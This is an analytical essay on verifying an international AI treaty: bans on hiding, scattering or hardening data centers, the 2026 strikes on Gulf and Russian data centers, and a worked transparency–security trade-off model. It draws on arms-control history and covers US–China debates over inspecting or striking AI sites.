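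Remote controls might make physical vulnerability less important. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, and hardware locks that stop chips from working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. With either, a state could harden a site against other enemies while its treaty partners could still turn it off. But a hacker who gained control of the switch could do enormous damage, and the host might find a way to remove the switch before breaking the agreement. The drafters leave these devices out of their withdrawal rules, although their monitoring article allows remote deactivation. They also mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

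### The Gulf strikes

Third countries are not necessarily safe hosts. In early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit several data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, which are separate groups of data centers. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy.

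Iran also claimed a later attack with cruise missiles. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July that they had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain.

No agreement on AI would have prevented these attacks, because the reported motives had nothing to do with stopping a dangerous AI project. The Revolutionary Guards said they struck Amazon because it supported the US military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington had made the region's data centers useful to US forces. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the strikes as part of a wider campaign to inflict economic pain, which also hit refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. A state that left its sites exposed to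 reassure China or the United States would also make them vulnerable to enemies with other reasons to attack.

Data centers outside the Gulf are also at risk. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes such attacks as a new front in war.

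Governments have begun to respond in ways a hardening ban would forbid. The UAE is urgently revising its plans for a giant AI campus that Iran has threatened to strike. Rochefort (2026), in *Guerre en Iran*, reports that the campus will now be designed like a military base, and Patrika's *Iran War* (2026) reports that the country intends to build underground.

As a partial answer, supporters of vulnerable sites could propose a treaty that allows protection against the weapons outsiders are likely to use but keeps sites exposed to the heavier weapons of the main parties. Walls and screens that stop a small drone would not stop a hypersonic missile, and *Superintelligence Strategy* considers above-ground data centers currently indefensible against such missiles. Such a limit would probably work better for drones than for cruise missiles, because protection that survives a large cruise missile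 starts to resemble a bunker. The permitted protection would also have to cover power and cooling, since AWS lost power as well as parts of its buildings.

Another answer is to rely on backups, which saved most of Amazon's customers. Backups work well for ordinary business data, but they weaken the threat of sabotage. If a developer keeps a copy of its half-trained model at a second site with enough chips, a rival who destroys the first site only delays the project. Consolidation would limit the number of second sites, but it would also make any outside attack more damaging. A country that moved its chips from 20 equal sites to five would lose a fifth of its computing in one successful strike, instead of a twentieth. The MIRI draft's exception for emergency transfers might let the country rescue some chips, if the roads were safe and the attack came slowly enough.

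### Security has to stay legal

A ban on hardening must still allow security against theft. A trained model is a set of files, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. An agreement that made theft easier would therefore spread the systems it was meant to contain. For this reason, the MIRI draft requires physical security at monitored sites to keep out intruders and prevent the removal of chips, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for much better protection of weights against terrorists and other rogue actors.

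Most measures fall clearly on one side or the other. The treatments below are illustrations and do not come from any draft.

| Measure | Main purpose | Treatment under a hardening ban |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, access controls, staff vetting | Stop theft and hacking | Allowed |
| Fences, guards, vehicle barriers | Stop intruders | Allowed |
| Backup power and fire protection | Keep the site running through accidents | Allowed, but not in a bunker |
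| Light screens against drones | Stop small weapons | Allowed up to an agreed strength |
| Deep burial or very thick roofs | Survive missiles and bombs | Banned |

Drone screens could also break the rule against concealment. A wire mesh over the cooling units might stop a drone while still letting analysts count the fans in satellite images, but a solid cover would hide them. The treaty could require mesh, or it could require the owner to open the cover on request, as START I did for the roofs of missile garages.

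Hacking is the hardest part to settle. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare cyberattacks on rival AI projects as an alternative to bombing them, and point out that a spy could easily get into most AI companies through a flaw in an iPhone or an office chat program. They also want those companies to keep terrorists from stealing their models. But fixing a flaw shuts out both terrorists and rival intelligence agencies. Since a treaty cannot keep software open to one and closed to the other, it should leave companies free to fix every flaw they find. Sabotage by hacking would then become harder over time, and rivals would have to rely more on agreed shutdown controls or on physical attack.

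Some owners would say they had buried a site to keep out thieves and eavesdroppers, and some would be telling the truth. A hardening rule should still be based on measurements of the roof rather than the owner's motive, because the concrete gives the same protection against a rival's missile whatever the motive.

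## Whether states would give up concealment and dispersal

Bans on hiding AI sites, scattering chips and hardening buildings all ask a state to give up protection that it could otherwise keep. In return, its rival would limit its own AI projects and follow the same rules. A government would probably accept this trade only if it believed four things:

1. The rival's restraint is worth more than a hidden AI project of its own.
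2. Openness would reveal cheating early enough to respond.
3. Openness would not make its data centers much easier to attack or its models much easier to steal.
4. The rival faces the same choice on similar terms.

The beliefs about cheating and exposure conflict, because the access that reveals cheating also reveals things a state wants to keep secret.

### What a hidden project would be worth

Hiding a large project is difficult. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. A small site is easier to hide but takes longer to complete a large training run. A hidden project is therefore most attractive to a government that expects big gains from modest amounts of computing.

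In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people) would give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed state. Such a state, he argues, could answer threats to its vital interests with nuclear threats, however advanced its rival's economy or weapons were.

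If Fearon is right, a secret project is worth less than its supporters think, but so is a rival's restraint, because a rival with AGI could do less harm. Giving up the project in return for that restraint looks better to a government that mainly fears losing control of AI, since its own secret project would be as dangerous as its rival's.

Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, correct or not. AI companies have strong incentives to promise investors dramatic capabilities. A foreign government that takes these promises seriously may want a hidden project even if it would gain little from one.

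### When enough monitoring is too much

States rarely agree to limit arms, even though limits would often save both sides money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this explanation incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by giving its rival's inspectors enough access.

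Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle to a deal is that inspectors would learn more than whether the other side is complying. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to give the monitoring side enough access to be confident of catching a cheat, without revealing so much that it would rather use the information than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow.

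Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that might respond with sanctions, more weapons or war. In a "closed" deal, the rival relies only on its own spies and sensors. The first state can be trusted to comply with such a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides jointly save by having a deal, G is the cheat's gain from success compared with its punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the next period. The left side is the most the state could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could expect to gain.

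The formula shows why AI needs frequent monitoring. A nuclear weapons program takes years, so λ is tiny for any one month. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so under a treaty with that limit, λ for a month would be close to 1. The chance of detection would then hardly matter, because τ is multiplied by (1 − λ), which is almost zero, and the owner would finish the run before anyone could respond. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods in which little can happen. An AI treaty would meet that assumption only if monitors checked the chips every few hours or days.

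An "open" deal adds inspectors, declarations or other access. Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But the monitoring side can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

The trade-off is worse for things that are small, spread over many sites or similar to civilian equipment, because inspectors need more access to check them. It is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same place. Data centers have most of these problems. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) adds that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Records that prove compliance could also show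 how quickly a country can mobilize its computing for war.

### A worked example

Some made-up numbers show how the trade-off could decide whether states accept a deal. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, compared with 0 for no deal. Cheating is worth 20 if the rival doesn't notice and −10 if it does. If the chance of detection is p, the state does at least as well by complying when

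10 ≥ 20(1 − p) − 10p,

which means p must be at least 1/3.

Now let t measure how open the state is, from 0 for completely closed to 1 for completely open, and suppose the chance of detection equals t. Openness also exposes the state to attack and theft, at a cost of E × t whether or not it cheats. It must choose t = 1/3 or more to reassure its rival, so exposure costs it at least E/3. The deal is better than nothing only if

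10 − E/3 ≥ 0,

so E can be at most 30.

A ban on concealment could help. If it doubles the chance of detection at any level of openness, the required openness, t, is only 1/6. A state then loses E/6 from exposure, and the limit on E rises to 60. A state with E = 45 would accept the deal, which it would refuse without the ban.

| Assumption | Detection needed | Openness needed | Largest acceptable E |
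|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 33% | 0.33 | 30 |
| A concealment ban doubles detection | 33% | 0.17 | 60 |
| The rival's satellites add 20 points to the chance of detection | 33% | 0.13 | 75 |
| Undetected cheating is worth 100 instead of 20 | 82% | 0.82 | 12 |

The doubling is the most doubtful assumption. A state already breaking the main limit would hardly hesitate to break the concealment rule too, so the ban has to work indirectly. If honest states leave their sites uncovered, a cover becomes a reason for suspicion. This could work for large sites, whose cooling equipment is hard to explain away, but it would do little for a cluster in an ordinary office building, which needs no cover.

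Giving up dispersal makes chips easier to monitor but also easier to destroy. If consolidation doubles both the chance of detection and E, the harm a state risks from each unit of openness, the state needs half as much openness but is no better off, because its total risk is unchanged.

The example also treats the value of each outcome as known, but governments often disagree about how much detection is enough. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind most likely to need inspections.

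Daley worries that AI would make such disputes worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the AI tools that find violations in a data center's records can also find its secrets.

### What earlier rivals were willing to show

At first, the United States and the Soviet Union mainly gave up what was already visible to satellites. American proposals in 1964 for a freeze similar to SALT I had failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's later success largely to better satellites, which made it possible to check the limits without inspectors.

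Between the world wars, the great powers made a similar choice. They limited large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain also resisted inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

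A large data center is easy to spot, like a battleship under construction, but its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, like those of an aircraft factory. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could also have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made monitoring easier at a large cost to the economy. A cap on all large AI training runs, whatever their purpose, involves a similar tradeoff.

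The INF Treaty is a more encouraging precedent because its verification went well beyond what satellites could see. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, but later decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. Two developments made openness easier to accept. American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones, and Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

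A state that refuses inspectors entry to a data center may be protecting something other than a forbidden training run. Other governments may misread the refusal, as happened with Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the agency that protected him. Saddam had reason to fear that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

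### Chinese nuclear secrecy

China does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, and for decades it had far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Chinese officials have long argued that a country with a smaller arsenal can't safely be as transparent. The argument makes military sense, because an attacker that doesn't know how many missiles China has or where they are can't be sure of destroying them all. The American plan for the MX also relied on hidden locations but let the Soviets count the missiles, whereas China has kept both the number and the locations uncertain.

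China's secrecy has limits. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in northwestern China, and others soon found a second large field near Hami. Crews had covered many of the silos with inflatable domes, which no treaty barred China from using. The domes hid the work inside, but they resembled covers at a known Chinese missile training site, which helped the researchers recognize the silos.

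As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, China has accepted hundreds of international inspections of chemical plants and other declared sites. Most data centers are probably more like chemical plants than missile bases, since they belong to companies and have mainly civilian uses. China would find a treaty harder to accept if it also covered data centers used by its military or intelligence services.

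Political disputes could also interrupt cooperation. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement that depended on regular inspections could break down for similar reasons, and each side would keep what it had already learned about the other.

### The bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had declared both plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had visited them regularly. A government deciding whether to declare its data centers would have reason to worry about this precedent.

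Iran's declarations probably did little to reveal where its enrichment plants were. An Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed Fordow in 2009, just after Iran had told the IAEA about it. But the agency's reports gave figures for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which supporters of the attack used to argue that the danger was urgent. Supporters of an attack on an inspected AI project could likewise use accurate reports that it was close to a dangerous capability.

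Hiding or burying a site doesn't guarantee its safety either. In 2007 Israel destroyed an undeclared reactor in Syria. Fordow, a declared Iranian enrichment plant, was deep inside a mountain, which made it harder to attack, but the United States still struck it with some of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs.

The attacks also soon led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A strike on a declared AI site could similarly lead its owner to expel inspectors from all its other declared sites.

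Coe and Vaynman used the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to illustrate their theory. The deal opened nonmilitary nuclear facilities to close monitoring but left out military bases, where inspections might have revealed targets to bomb. They considered monitoring the nonmilitary sites low-risk because it would reveal few other military secrets. The 2025 strikes showed another risk, that an attacker might want to destroy the inspected plants themselves. Inspectors in Iraq had threatened Saddam's security, but Iran was vulnerable even if inspectors saw only its nuclear program.

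The United States and China are in a stronger position than Iran because they have nuclear weapons. Mueller notes that a state can prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate as well as by hiding or protecting its sites. Both countries already pay for forces that could retaliate, so a declared data center in either is much less exposed to open bombing. The threat works less well against sabotage that is small or hard to trace. It also does little for countries that could not retaliate effectively, which may have the most reason to hide their data centers.

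### Leaders, followers and companies

A country that leads in AI has reasons both to refuse openness and to accept it. Inspectors might learn how its laboratories train their best models, and a rival could use that knowledge to catch up. Daley argues that a leader has no incentive to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to become permanent. In the worked example, such a leader is the state that values undetected cheating at 100. Its rival would need an 82 percent chance of detecting cheating to trust it, and the leader would refuse if E were above about 12.

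A state with a small or temporary lead has more to gain from giving up concealment and dispersal. It can't be sure of staying ahead, and it may fear that a desperate rival will attack its data centers. Mueller suggests that openness could reassure such a rival, though he expects actions to count for more than promises. He also sees a conflict between reassurance and defense: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

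A state that is behind gains more from the leader's restraint but may not want to freeze its own position. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first, copy it through espionage and then put it to better use. With this plan, China would lose something if the United States slowed down.

China would also have to declare chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Coe and Vaynman's argument applies directly, because the register that would help verify an AI agreement would also help Washington find the smugglers. An amnesty for chips already in the country might solve this problem, but American officials would have to give up the chance to punish the buyers.

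A ban on concealment would probably reveal more about China's data centers than about American ones, because local permits, company announcements and journalists already reveal a lot about the latter. The Soviet Union, in a similar position, expected compensation for giving up secrecy, and China might too. Access to better chips would be an obvious request, but it would also strengthen China's AI projects.

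The US government would also have to persuade or compel American companies to cooperate. The companies would bear many of the costs of inspections, separate buildings and moving chips, while the whole country would benefit from Chinese restraint. Companies also have their own reasons to spread computing over several sites, such as finding enough electricity and keeping services running when one site fails. Mueller expects private firms to resist costly security measures if they don't see the need, and he thinks it would be politically difficult to deliberately make American data centers vulnerable.

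Better security could make openness harder to accept. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found leading American AI data centers vulnerable to spying and relatively cheap sabotage. While they remain vulnerable, a visiting inspector may add little to the risk. Once companies fix the weaknesses, an inspector becomes one of the few remaining ways in, so companies have more to lose by admitting one.

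Vaynman and Volpe are more optimistic about companies, partly because their proposal would require less of them. They suggest that leading states and firms form an "AI cartel" to set common standards for military AI, such as distinct hardware or watermarks. Firms might join to keep access to valuable markets or to get help with the costs of complying. Some firms might also declare their data centers for these reasons, though a product's watermark reveals much less than letting a rival's inspectors into the building.

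### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have discussed AI, but their public positions are still far from a deal to trade openness for restraint. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That month, China proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Neither government offered its rival's inspectors access to data centers.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. By early September, the two governments were preparing to hold their first formal talks on AI safety in the middle of the month, according to a Reuters report cited in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, so "first" may refer to the new channel. The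 planned subjects included AI-driven cyberattacks, which the two sides could discuss without opening any data centers to inspection.

American policy on chips has also been mixed. *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, notes that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but decided to allow sales of NVIDIA's H200. Two CNAS analysts, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, recommend talks on military AI that would help prevent accidents without setting unrealistic limits on the technology. Such talks would be easier to start than negotiations over data centers because neither side would have to reveal where its chips are.

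On August 27, CNAS published Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which became known for the idea of attacking Chinese data centers. Wilkins (2026) put the idea in a headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The report's executive summary recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would explore when and how the United States might try to block a Chinese AGI project, but it does not mention military strikes. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

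Stokes went further at an online event on September 4, according to 蕃新聞. He discussed options ranging from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical attacks on the data centers that train or run China's AGI, and acknowledged that attacks could lead to full-scale war. He also wanted agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary.

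A declaration of China's data centers could supply some of that intelligence. Chinese officials might reasonably refuse to make one while analysts in Washington were discussing strikes. But secrecy is also risky, because an American government that knew less about China's projects might attack a harmless site by mistake.

CNAS does not speak for the US government, and Stokes presented intervention as a possibility to study. He also writes in his summary that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and that it is the main goal in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community. Both points weaken the case for a risky attack and suggest that China may not value American restraint on AGI very highly.

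William Hartung, an American defense analyst, responded that attacking a data center that might be used for AGI would be extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets including the American mainland. Hu was not announcing Chinese policy, but the exchange shows how a proposal about data centers could turn into a dispute about nuclear war.

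Some analysts also want data centers to be better protected, whatever China does. After the Iranian strikes on data centers in the Gulf, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread data centers over more places. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Both recommendations conflict with putting chips in a few exposed sites. They conflict less with a ban on concealment, because a country could spread out its data centers and still declare all of them.

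### Disclosing sites in stages

States could start with a more limited agreement. Daley suggests that the United States and China consider reciprocal warning, in which each would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Each would give up less because neither would have to limit its AI, but the benefit would also be smaller because a rival could keep developing dangerous systems as long as it declared them.

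Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. This history supports starting with a limited agreement, though it doesn't show that every limited agreement leads to a stronger one.

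States could first exchange lists of their largest data centers, many of which outsiders have already found. This would reveal little new information, but it would let them practice comparing records and handling mistakes. They could then track new chips as they left the factory. Last, they could disclose smaller sites and records of how the chips were used, which would expose the most. The early stages would therefore provide the least protection against secret training.

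Each side would also have to decide what counts as an equal exchange. If both disclosed ten data centers, the country with fewer in total would reveal a larger share of its computing. They could instead each disclose sites holding a fifth of their chips, but to check that share, each would need to know the other's total, which might also be secret.

A random choice of regions could avoid this problem. The United States suggested a version of it in its 1962 proposal for general disarmament. Suppose each country divides its territory into ten regions, and its rival picks two at random to inspect. If a cheat has hidden sites in two regions and inspectors find everything in the regions they search, the chance that they find at least one site is

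1 − (8/10 × 7/9) ≈ 38 percent.

That is above the one-third needed in the worked example, although the country has opened only a fifth of its territory. The chance of detection would rise to about 78 percent if the cheat spread its sites over five regions. It would fall to 20 percent if they were all in one region, and inspectors would then have to search four regions to get above one-third. Random inspection therefore discourages a cheat from dispersing its hidden sites. It also requires that the cheat be unable to move chips out of a region after its rival chooses to inspect it, which would be hard to ensure for a few servers in a van.

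Outside inspectors could reduce how much each side learns about the other. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could report only whether a state was complying. The MIRI draft loses much of this protection because everything its technical body receives goes to both Washington and Beijing. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He says researchers have reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from showing that the same methods would work against a determined government.

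The technical work could start before governments agree on limits. Daley cites the precedent of an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Those methods later became part of the test ban's verification system. AI is changing too quickly for such a long effort, so he recommends short rounds of tests involving laboratories, chipmakers and governments. The tests could measure how quickly a method detects a training run and what else it reveals. The results would give governments better estimates of the chance of detection and of E in the worked example.

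Disclosure would be hard to reverse even if it happened in stages. If the United States stopped limiting its AI projects, China could resume its own, but American officials would still know where China's data centers were. A missile crew can move a launcher after showing it to a satellite, but moving a large data center could take years. A government might therefore reasonably demand more than a temporary promise before revealing a data center that its rival had not found.
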